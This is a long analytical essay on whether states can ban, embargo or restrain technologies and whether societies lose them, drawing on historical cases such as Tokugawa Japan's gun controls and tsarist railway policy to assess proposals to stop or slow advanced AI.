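# Can states stop a technology, and can societies lose one? The historical evidence and what it implies for advanced AI

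## What it means for a state to stop a technology and for a society to lose one

Technologies usually fall out of use because something better replaces them. Less often, a government forbids a technology or tries to keep it from foreigners, or a society forgets how to make something that earlier generations made routinely. Historians and political scientists have mostly studied the bans, while archaeologists and anthropologists have mostly studied the forgetting. Their research bears on whether a powerful state can stop people from using a technology or stop it from spreading, and whether technical skills disappear when states and institutions collapse.

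Advanced AI gives both questions practical importance. In November 2026 two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, were promoting a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Judging whether such a law could work depends partly on how earlier ones fared, and readers of that history disagree. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will always build a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They write for Mechanize, a company with a commercial stake in automating work. Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI governance, takes a different view in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. He lists dozens of technologies that governments, firms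 or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network. Whether societies can lose a technology matters to anyone who expects a war or a disaster to set AI back, or who wonders whether the survivors could rebuild it.

The two camps disagree less about events than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues grant that governments can delay a technology or regulate its use, and many of Maas's cases are delays. Writers can disagree about whether a thirty-year delay counts as a success, so the terms need defining before the evidence can settle the question.

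### Suppression, embargo and restraint

*Suppression* means that a state prevents people from using or developing a technology inside its own territory. The Casar and Sanders bill would be suppression. An *embargo* is a state's attempt to keep a technology it has from reaching other countries. *Restraint* means that those who could build or use a technology, including firms and laboratories as well as governments, decide not to. International bans usually combine restraint and suppression, since each government first agrees to restrain itself and then has to suppress the technology among its own citizens.

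The views of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, make little sense without these distinctions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". A paragraph later he proposes slowing autocracies down for a few years by denying them the chips they need and the machines that make those chips. He doubts that suppression or agreed restraint would work worldwide, but he favours an embargo. His own firm has also practised restraint on a small scale. By November, Common Dreams reported, it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment.

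Each kind of stopping can fail in its own way. Suppression fails when people carry on in secret. An embargo fails when smugglers, emigrants or spies take the technology abroad, but even one that prevents all leaks can fail if foreigners invent the technology independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium, and Barnett and colleagues treat such coincidences as the normal pattern of invention. Sometimes just knowing that a technology works helps others develop it, and border controls cannot stop that news. In a later essay, *Technically Lost* (2026), Maas mentions the common view that the American thermonuclear test of 1952 spurred on the Soviet project by showing that such a bomb was possible.

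Restraint lasts only as long as the state wants to maintain it, and it is hard to recognise from outside. A government that drops a weapon because its engineers think it will never work has not really restrained itself. Maas concedes in *Paths Untaken* that motives are difficult to determine, and that in some of his cases the decision-makers apparently thought the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant. He also warns of the opposite mistake, in which later observers assume that a state which gave up a project must have known it was hopeless. Some cases fit none of the definitions neatly. According to Maas, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

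Maas reserves "restraint" for a decision to hold back indefinitely. A wider sense that includes temporary decisions is more useful here because it lets us measure how long restraint lasts.

### Measuring success

An attempt to stop a technology can be judged by how long the stop lasted, how far use of the technology fell, and whether rivals went ahead without the country or firm that held back. An attempt can do well on one of these counts and badly on another.

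How long a ban has lasted means little until one knows how soon the technology would have given anyone an advantage. Human cloning is the standard example of a technology that the world has declined to develop. Barnett and colleagues accept it as an apparent counterexample to their thesis, but note that it became feasible only about one generation ago and would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. If they are right, the bans on cloning have hardly come under pressure yet. Conversely, a short embargo can succeed if its aim is modest. Amodei wants democratic countries to gain a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully, so an embargo that collapsed after five years might still have achieved his aim.

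Use is hard to measure. People hide what the law forbids, so official counts run low. Use may also fall for reasons unrelated to a ban. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined without being banned. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. If a government had banned electric cars in 1905, the ban would now look successful. The proper comparison is with the use there would have been without the ban, which historians can usually only estimate.

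A state that eliminates a technology from its territory may suffer if neighbouring rivals keep it. How much it suffers depends on the available substitutes. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments could constrain nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do much the same job at a similar price. If they are right, the successful suppression of a replaceable technology is weak evidence that states could suppress one with no replacement, and they think AI has none.

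### Two kinds of state power

Whether powerful states are better able to stop technologies than weak ones depends on what "powerful" means. The sociologist Michael Mann separated two meanings of the word in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), an essay that political scientists still use.

*Despotic power* is a ruler's ability to decide without negotiating with society. *Infrastructural power* is a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of a state with much despotic power and little infrastructural power is imperial China. The emperor, as Son of Heaven, in principle owned the whole country and could do as he liked with anyone in it, but he had few means of reaching most people. Mann compares such rulers to the queen in Lewis Carroll who orders beheadings, since anyone out of her sight is fairly safe. An emperor of this sort could outlaw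 a tool without being able to ensure that a smith in a distant province stopped making it.

Modern democracies are the reverse. Their governments can tax income at source, call up stored information about nearly everyone and enforce a decision within the day almost anywhere in the country. Yet their leaders cannot simply seize property or override the law, and Mann describes these states as feeble in relation to the dominant groups in their societies. A democracy might therefore be fully able to enforce a ban on a technology but never pass one, because the technology's owners are among those dominant groups. Amodei makes a similar complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest measures on AI struggle to pass.

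Calling both imperial China and modern Britain "strong states" therefore hides an important difference, because deciding on a ban and enforcing it take different kinds of power. Some states have had a good deal of both kinds. Mann puts Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in that class, though he thinks their despotism probably reduced their reach into society, since neither mobilised its population in the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did.

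Mann also finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has fluctuated without a trend. An early modern ruler's failure to enforce a ban is therefore weaker evidence of what a present-day government could do than one might think. But Mann stresses that none of the techniques behind this growth, which include literacy, coinage, standard measures, and fast transport and messages, belongs to the state alone. People evading a ban can use them too, as smugglers do when they travel on better roads.

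Mann's distinction needs two qualifications when applied to technology. First, the two kinds of power can reinforce each other. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article on the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power is used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. Second, both kinds describe what a state can do at home. They help explain suppression and the border controls that an embargo needs, but a state that wants to influence foreign builders also needs leverage abroad, which Mann's two terms do not cover.

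### What a society loses when it loses a technology

The phrase "lost technology" is as loose as "strong state". In *Technically Lost*, Maas distinguishes five things that can be lost. The examples below come from his lists of cases.

- Loss of artefacts: no original survives. NASA no longer has the original high-quality tapes of the Apollo 11 moon landing, probably because staff recorded over them during a tape shortage.
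- Loss of awareness: people forget that the thing ever existed, or cannot be sure that it did. The medieval Middle East had a sophisticated printing industry that used cast tin plates, and scholars rediscovered it only recently.
- Design loss: nobody any longer knows how to make it. The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so closely that its composition is still in dispute.
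- Loss of meaning: the objects survive and their purpose does not. Roman dodecahedra are small hollow objects of copper alloy, and nobody knows what the Romans did with them.
- Production-base loss: people know the design, but the skills, suppliers, plant or materials have gone. Metallurgists understand the make-up of Damascus steel reasonably well and still cannot reproduce it reliably, partly because the original ores ran out.

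One technology can suffer several of these losses at once, and they call for different precautions. A good archive guards against design loss but does very little about an exhausted mine or a demolished factory. Maas also grades his cases by depth of loss, and finds very few technologies that nobody has since recovered or equalled.

That finding depends on where one looks. In *local loss* a skill vanishes from one society while others keep it, and in *global loss* it vanishes everywhere. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2011 that no species of technology had ever gone globally extinct, and Maas reports that the counterexamples people sent in, such as 8-track players, all turned out to survive somewhere. Kelly's claim is compatible with much local loss. Wheeled carts disappeared from the Middle East for centuries while other regions went on using them, and the carts in Europe were of no benefit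 to a Middle Eastern farmer. A society can recover from a local loss by borrowing the skill from people who kept it, if it is in contact with them, but it can recover from a global loss only by reinventing the skill.

A society can also lose a technology without collapsing. The Royal Navy had made lemon juice a standard protection against scurvy by 1799, but it switched to an ineffective substitute in 1860 and lost the cure until researchers rediscovered it in the early twentieth century. Britain was then at the height of its power. Anyone who looks for lost skills only among fallen states will miss such cases, and may blame collapse for losses that would have happened anyway.

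A society with full archives can still lose a skill, largely because of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and by working with experts, and that nobody has fully written down. A novice can read that dough should be kneaded until it feels right without knowing what right feels like. Advanced engineering also depends on tacit knowledge. NASA kept the design documents for the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, but its engineers had to re-engineer almost all of it when they returned to it in 2013. The original builders had worked by trial and error and made each engine by hand, and they never recorded its quirks. They did not fully understand some of the engine's behaviour themselves, so they could not have written down everything they knew. Maas is struck by how quickly such knowledge decays once production ends, in some cases in little more than a decade.

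### The parts of an AI system

Whether a state could stop AI, or a society could lose it, depends on which part of AI is involved. AI here means models of the kind behind today's chatbots. Such a model begins as a huge collection of more or less random numbers. During training, software runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. The finished numbers, called the *model weights*, are an ordinary computer file, so a thief can copy them, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

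Training and running a model both require specialised *chips*, which perform many simple calculations in parallel and can be made only with highly specialised equipment. The supply of chips may determine how fast the whole field advances. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later. Developers house thousands of chips in *data centres*, buildings with the electricity, cooling and cabling to make them work together. A customer can rent that computing power from another continent, so a ban on exporting chips does not by itself stop foreigners from using them.

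The remaining part is *training know-how*, which includes knowing which data to choose, which algorithms to use, how to keep thousands of chips working on one job, and how to notice when the job is going wrong. Some of this is in published papers, some is a trade secret, and some is presumably tacit knowledge held by people who have done it before.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 cover nearly the whole inventory. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from there, and protect model weights and confidential algorithmic information. He also wants stricter measures against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and so acquires some of its abilities without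 access to its weights. His emphasis on algorithmic secrets is a little surprising, because in January he had written that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", and that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right data and enough computation. If that were entirely true, there would be few secrets worth protecting, and a country that forgot how to use its chips would soon relearn as long as it still had them.

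## Theories of when rulers block a technology and when rivals force them to adopt it

Mann's two kinds of power help explain which states can carry out a ban, but not why a ruler would want one. New technology usually makes a country richer, and a ruler can tax the extra wealth. Yet in the early nineteenth century some European emperors resisted railways and factories while other countries built them. Scholars offer two main explanations. A ruler may block a technology because he fears it will lead to his overthrow, and he may later accept it because foreign rivals have made refusing it even more dangerous.

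### Why a ruler would refuse a profitable technology

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, use a mathematical model to explain why rulers block innovation. Innovation can weaken the advantages that keep a ruler in office, which they call the *political replacement effect*. New industries enrich merchants and manufacturers, who can then compete for power, and factory towns bring together workers who may rebel. Great economic change also makes an army less useful, because a ruler who could once concentrate his troops in a few restless regions has to spread them thinly when trouble might come from anywhere.

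As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that adopting a technology would bring a ruler 20 in extra revenue, and that holding power is worth 100 to him. If adoption also raises his chance of losing power by 0.3, he expects to lose 0.3 × 100 = 30. Adopting would leave him 10 worse off, so he blocks the technology, however much his subjects would have gained from it. Now suppose that nothing else changes, but a neighbour is arming, and refusing the technology brings a 0.2 chance of conquest that adopting it would remove. Blocking would now leave him 0.2 × 100 = 20 worse off, while adopting would still leave him only 10 worse off, so he adopts.

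A ruler's subjects might promise him a share of the new wealth in return for allowing the technology. But once he has lost power he cannot make them pay, so he has no reason to believe the promise.

Older theories held that people block a new technology when it would lose them money, as when it would ruin a trade they own. Acemoglu and Robinson think this cannot be the main reason. A group that kept its political power could tax the winners and come out ahead, so it should resist only when its power is at risk. They point to the British landed aristocracy, which supported industrialisation even though it reduced land values, and continued to dominate politics for generations.

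In this theory, rulers are more likely to block a technology where they and the landlords live off land worked by serfs. Their income from the land does not grow with technology, and they could lose all of it in a revolution. Blocking is also more likely where workers are poorly educated, because they get less out of new machines and adoption therefore brings smaller gains.

### Why insecure rulers block and others adopt

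In the model, rulers adopt a new technology when they are very secure or when they face fierce competition, and block it only when they are in between.

The reason lies in two probabilities. Let μ stand for the advantage that a sitting ruler has over his challengers, and α for the factor by which the technology multiplies output. If he adopts, he keeps power with probability ½ + μ. If he blocks, he keeps it with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Here γ measures how much larger his advantage is when nothing disturbs it, and the last term is the price of holding back growth, since subjects are readier to replace a ruler who keeps them poor. (Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1.) A ruler who adopts also has a richer country to tax, so he adopts when

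α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The table applies this condition to a technology that raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and causes enough upheaval to cut the ruler's advantage to a third (γ = 3). These numbers are also only illustrative.

| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance of keeping power if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | 0.02 | 52% | 46% | Adopts |
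| Some advantage, but insecure | 0.15 | 65% | 85% | Blocks |
| Unassailable | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | Adopts |

The first ruler has almost no advantage to protect, and his subjects will probably remove him if he withholds something useful. Acemoglu and Robinson put the politicians of the nineteenth-century United States in this position. The unassailable ruler will survive whatever he does, so he gains by allowing the technology and collecting the revenue. Their examples of this type are the landed elites of Britain and, from the 1850s, Germany. The ruler in the middle row has much to protect and could lose it. For him, a 10 per cent gain does not make up for a fall in his chance of survival from 85 to 65 per cent.

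Even in the model, this kind of blocking does not outlast the ruler who does it. Every newcomer who seizes power adopts the waiting technology at once and only later, as a sitting ruler, begins to block the next one, so technology advances a step with each change of ruler. When Acemoglu and Robinson add income from land to the model, these steps can eventually make the new economy so valuable that sitting rulers stop blocking, though this may take a very long time.

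### Railways in Austria and Russia

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical cases are two emperors who had much to protect and feared losing it. Francis I of Austria was a young ruler when the French Revolution frightened his court in the 1790s. He and his senior officials came to believe that industry would create a class of factory workers who would carry revolutionary ideas. His government opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land. He rejected a proposal for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria got its first line only after he died in 1835, and even then the government under Metternich kept to his general policy. Revolution still came in 1848, and afterwards the state freed the peasants and began to promote industry vigorously.

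Nicholas I of Russia, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, came to the throne amid an attempted coup. His government held back factories and railways because it feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move about. Acemoglu and Robinson count only one railway line built in his reign. That is too low, since the lines from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo and to Moscow both opened under him, but Russia still had very few railways for its size. Defeat in the Crimean War ended the policy. His successor, Alexander II, concluded that backward technology had left Russia open to attack, and he started a large programme of railway building and freed the serfs. The old fears turned out to be well founded, as industrialisation brought unrest in the cities and, in 1905, a revolution.

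Austria's resistance lasted about half a century and Russia's about thirty years. Neither emperor needed much infrastructural power to block railways, because nobody can build a long railway in secret. Francis had the final say on every railway proposal, so he could stop one by refusing his consent. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, concludes from a survey of bans that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Austrian railways met the first and last conditions.

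It is harder to establish how much the two emperors held their countries back. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. Between 1800 and 1860, Austria-Hungary rose from 7 to 11 and Russia from 6 to 8, while Germany rose from 8 to 15. But Spain also rose from 7 to 11, and Italy only from 8 to 10, and they describe no ruler blocking industry in either country. Slow growth evidently had other causes too. The later figures fit their argument better, at least for Austria-Hungary, which had reached 32 by 1913 and overtaken both Spain and Italy.

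The more serious weakness is that nobody has measured how secure these rulers were. Prussia's landowners opposed industry in the first half of the century and accepted it in the second, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the change to an alliance with industrialists that made the landowners safer. They may be right, but they concede that they have no theory of when such alliances form. They also treat the Crimean defeat both as evidence of a foreign threat and as a blow to the tsar's security at home. With so much freedom in assigning causes, one could fit the model to many different histories, and they call their interpretations "necessarily speculative". The evidence about motive is firmer, since several historians of Russia and Austria independently describe governments that held back industry because they feared revolution.

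### A statistical test of lobbying

Industries can also get technologies banned by lobbying. According to Sandberg, Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949 largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) tested whether lobbying generally affects how technologies spread, using data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries.

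One indirect test of whether lobbies slow the spread of technologies compares two groups of technologies. Some compete with a close predecessor, as margarine does with butter, and the makers of the older product have a reason to ask for protection. Others have no such competitor and therefore no obvious lobby against them. Countries also differ in how hard their political institutions make it to put up barriers. If lobbies do slow technologies down, institutions should matter more for technologies with a close predecessor than for those without. The comparison helps rule out the explanation that well-governed countries adopt everything faster, because that would affect both groups alike.

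Comin and Hobijn found the predicted difference for every institutional measure they considered relevant. They estimated that the effect represents 50 per cent of the observed variation in how technologies spread, as quoted in Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*.

The result needs some caution because the test infers lobbying from a pattern. Institutions might affect the replacement of old equipment in other ways, such as by making it easier or harder to dismiss the workers who operate it. The data also concern technologies that spread, so they can show lobbies slowing a technology but not preventing one from spreading at all. Nor does the finding settle the argument about motives. Butter producers fear for their income, the motive that Acemoglu and Robinson consider secondary. Both accounts could be true, since a ruler who feels secure in power may still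 protect an industry whose support he values.

### One empire or many states

Competition between states can help explain why so much new technology is adopted even if established interests resist it everywhere. Historians of technology call it Cardwell's Law that no nation stays very creative for long, but another has always taken over. As Milner and Solstad report, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that nations lose their creativity because conservative groups eventually capture government policy and slow technological change. He argues that other nations take over because the world is politically divided. Where many states compete, those groups cannot win in all of them, and a state that gives way to them risks falling behind its neighbours.

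The *fragmentation argument* is that a single empire can stop a project everywhere with one decision, while an inventor turned away by one small state can try the next. Suppose any given ruler has an 80 per cent chance of blocking a technology. Ten states deciding independently would then have only about an 11 per cent chance of all blocking it (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Rulers rarely decide independently, however. In the decades after the French Revolution, the governments in Vienna, St Petersburg and Berlin were all suspicious of railways, for much the same reason. Some countries, Britain above all, did not share this fear, and that broke the pattern. The number of states probably matters less than whether at least one capable state disagrees with the others. The usual examples for the fragmentation argument, Ming China's ships and Tokugawa Japan's guns, are also less straightforward than they look.

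Milner and Solstad looked for the effect of competition between states in data on twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. They found that countries adopted technologies faster in periods when power was spread among more states, and that changes in the concentration of power came before changes in adoption. They argue that this happens because leaders who feel exposed to attack or coercion are more willing to overrule domestic opponents of change. The dataset has more than 90,000 observations, but the whole world shares one distribution of power in any given year, and that distribution has had only a few major shifts since 1820. The number of observations therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

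Their work also points to a limit on the fragmentation argument, though they do not emphasise it. Most countries invent very little and take nearly all their new technology from abroad. In 1995 the seven largest industrial countries accounted for about 84 per cent of the world's research spending. If only two or three countries can develop a technology, an agreement among them would be enough to ban it, even in a world of nearly two hundred states.

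Another objection to the fragmentation argument is that centralised states have often been good at adopting technology. After 1868, Japan's new government took power from the great regional lords and entrusted much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and the country industrialised rapidly. Alexander II's railways were a state project. Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind and had ten years to catch up, also relied on central command. In all three cases, foreign competition motivated a strong government that had the means to act. A region can therefore be divided into rival states that are each centralised, and the combination may speed adoption more than either feature alone. The fragmentation argument applies best to an empire with no serious rivals, whose rulers can persist in a mistake for a long time.

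### Competition as a process of selection

Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed a more general version of the argument in academic work published in 2015. Milner and Solstad describe leaders who notice a threat and respond to it, but in Dafoe's theory competition also affects societies whose leaders notice no threat. A society that uses a more effective technology gains resources and can put pressure on others, who must then copy it or lose ground. Eventually most of the surviving societies have adopted the technology, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe responded to the old saying that technology only opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

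Many historians and sociologists dislike this way of thinking. When they study an invention closely, they find quarrels, dead ends and choices that could have gone differently, and they conclude that people shape technology. Dafoe accepts much of this at the scale they study. He compares them to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and who dismiss a colleague for observing, correctly but without an explanation, that the height of the sea follows the Moon. In his view, a community can depart from the pattern for decades, and selection becomes visible only over long periods and across many societies.

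Japan is Dafoe's central case, and also one of Acemoglu and Robinson's. Its rulers had kept out most foreign trade and influence for more than two centuries when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with steamships and a display of cannon fire. He promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could from the West. In Dafoe's reading, Japan's earlier path was a real choice, but it could last only as long as the Western powers left the country alone. His milder example is Britain, where small local power stations suited the country's taste for local democracy but gave way to a national grid when the pressures of war made them too expensive.

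The theory applies only where a technology gives its users a real advantage in war or trade and those users can reach the people who refuse it. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Selection also takes time. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he notes that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still push a government to reform. His theory allows for considerable restraint where competition is weak or a technology gives little advantage. It is therefore more modest than the claim by Barnett and colleagues that people will always build a sufficiently advantageous technology.

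However, this theory is difficult to test. Leaders surely do often anticipate competition instead of waiting to be beaten, but this means that almost any adoption can count as a response to competition that never happened. Dafoe concedes that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could explain adoption equally well. He chose Japan because the pressure there was so plain, and he admits that most cases are much less clear. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing, and anyone using a theory built on military pressure risks the same mistake.

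Critics also suspect that talk of inevitability gives people an excuse for what they were going to do anyway. Dafoe works for a company that builds advanced AI, so the suspicion has some force in his case. He replies that people who want to change the course of history should know where the system will resist change, so that they can work on changes that will last.

### Whether every possible technology arrives in the end

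In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a still more sweeping idea, the *technological completion conjecture*, which Sandberg quotes. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. The conjecture does not depend on rivalry between states. As Sandberg presents it, difficult things tend to become easier to do and more widespread over time, and for almost anything that can be done, some individual or small group will eventually want to do it. Sandberg mentions He Jiankui, who altered the genes of human embryos without state oversight.

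The conjecture is false if taken literally, as Sandberg acknowledges. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a civilisation with finite time and materials will never build most of them. The version that matters claims only that a civilisation could acquire any significant capability that somebody in it wanted. This version is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s. Nobody completed most of it until 1991, although the workshops of his time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. The machine's eventual completion supports the conjecture, but for a government that would be satisfied with a thirty-year delay, the wait of about 170 years is at least as strong evidence that long delays are possible.

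Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a position between inevitability and accident that fits such cases better. He argues that chance and policy have a large influence on when technologies appear, in what order and in what form. Inventors can combine existing parts in far too many ways to explore them all, and a design that gets an early lead attracts the money and talent that keep it ahead. But he expects the major kinds of technology to appear eventually in most versions of history, because the laws of nature are the same for everyone and people can discover them by many routes.

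If Clancy is right, influencing the order of inventions may be more realistic than preventing any of them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the Americas their great epidemics. He therefore wants policy to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. Dafoe supports the idea but doubts that it can work often. Someone would have to identify two technological paths that are both open, foresee where each leads, and persuade people with money to take the better one. Businesses already compete to find the next workable technology, so even the first task is hard.

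Sandberg remains pessimistic about dangerous technologies that need only small, cheap facilities. No ban in his survey was completely effective, and he expects somebody will eventually develop these technologies even if they are illegal. An emperor could block a railway because its builders needed his permission, but people working in a private laboratory may not need anyone's permission.

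## Four historical attempts: Japanese guns, Chinese ships, Ottoman printing and British machinery

Gunsmiths, shipowners and printers can work on a much smaller scale than railway companies, so a ruler who wants to stop them has to find them first. Writers debating whether states can stop a technology often cite four such cases. In the popular versions, Japan's shoguns gave up guns, Ming China's emperors gave up ocean-going ships, and the Ottoman sultans banned printing. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills and machines from foreigners. Historians who checked the records found that some of these bans were much narrower than commonly believed, and that the Ottoman ban may never have existed.

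### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, muskets fired by a smouldering cord, to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. By 1600, when Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle, the lord of Sendai could field 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,700 men. Ieyasu and his heirs then governed as *shoguns*, or military rulers, until 1867. They had good reason to care who owned guns, because they left more than two hundred regional lords with their own domains and soldiers.

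Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, made the Japanese case famous with his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018), Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and lived almost without them for over 200 years. He attributed much of this to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, who preferred swords and resented a weapon that let peasants kill their social superiors. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1979) was struck that Japan had in effect abolished guns slowly and without ever formally banning them. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin recommended Japan's experience to the whole world as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

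The shogunate restricted the making of guns. In 1607 it made the town of Nagahama the only authorised centre for guns and powder (Galindo García 2026, *Tools and regalia*). Smiths there could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to Edo, the shogun's capital (now Tokyo). A resident magistrate enforced these rules and paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to look for secret customers.

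The shoguns also kept the lords' wives and heirs in Edo as virtual hostages, had guards at road checkpoints search travellers for smuggled guns, and from 1639 limited foreign trade to a few supervised channels. But they relied on the lords to carry out their orders inside the domains, and many lords only pretended to obey. In 1661 the shogunate ordered that hunters' guns be licensed, and it had to repeat the order in 1675. Galindo García notes that J. F. van Overmeer Fischer, a Dutchman who worked at the trading post in Nagasaki, thought Japan's laws were too severe for anyone to apply strictly.

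Perrin's best-known evidence is the fall in production, but writers disagree about what his numbers mean. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, reports that by 1673 the government had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. Galindo García gives the same two numbers as the total output of Nagahama between 1625 and 1673. The first reading implies about 190 guns a year and the second about eight. Both figures are very small for a warrior class that made up about 6 per cent of the population.

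But smiths also made guns in Sakai, a port near Osaka, and production there grew during the first decades of peace, from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. It later collapsed. Galindo García gives two figures for the years around 1700, one of about 500 guns and another of fewer than 50.

Most of the demand came from farmers, who needed guns against the deer and boar that ate their crops. Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have found large numbers of guns listed in village and domain records, and Enomoto collects their counts. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836, by which time, on Perrin's account, Japan had been almost free of guns for two centuries. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns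 and the samurai only 200.

One estimate puts the number of guns in circulation at 150,000 to 200,000, but it is based on the size of the samurai population, so the real number could be much higher. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), which Galindo García draws on, David Howell argues that for most of the period people saw village guns as farm implements rather than weapons. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, and the farmer borrowed it for a season or a year under a licence written on a wooden tag. The village kept track of the licences and could refuse one. Enomoto mentions a man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it to a neighbour because the village thought him selfish.

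Some lords did take guns away. In the Kishū domain, one survey registered about 7,000 village guns for hunting or protecting crops, and officials confiscated about 8,000 others. These figures suggest that the controls were not merely for show, despite the village counts. But inspectors in the 1830s still found unregistered guns in 498 villages of the Kantō, the region around Edo and the one the shogunate governed most closely. They chose to register those guns and promised not to punish the owners.

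The rules worked best at keeping people from shooting each other. An ordinance of 1610 threatened destruction for any village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and peasants also came to an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Peasants who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. The main exception was the Amakusa (or Shimabara) uprising of 1637–38, in which rebels used guns against government troops and most of the rebels died. The lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the survivors in his territory, but his successor, whom the shogunate had appointed, gave them back in 1639.

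Samurai did not reject guns either. Between 1608 and 1621 eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject, and in 1620 the shogun made a ceremonial salvo part of the New Year celebrations. But for samurai the gun became an heirloom and a badge of rank, so there was little reason to improve it. The Japanese knew from 1643 of flintlocks, which fired with a spark instead of a burning cord, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721. Nobody adopted them, and in 1850 most Japanese guns were still of much the same kind as in 1600.

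The standstill ended under foreign pressure. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets of a Dutch pattern, and contractors had finished 8,000 by 1861, according to Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo. By then the muskets were out of date. In a trial before the lord of Satsuma in 1865, expert matchlock gunners fired at a metal target 200 yards away and mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle drove every bullet halfway into the metal. Satsuma bought at least 6,000 foreign guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, and its troops helped overthrow the shogunate.

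Historians still disagree about why gun-making declined. Lupusyonderboy quotes two who attribute the decline to peace. Peter Lorge thinks the end of the wars made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman thinks guns went out of style because war ended. Alexander Astroth argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended both manufacture and innovation. The Sakai figures partly support Astroth, since output grew for decades after the last big battles and the steepest falls followed stricter gun laws. But they exaggerate the decline, because local smiths took over much of the village trade, often without permission. The two explanations also overlap, since the shoguns maintained peace partly by keeping weapons from their rivals.

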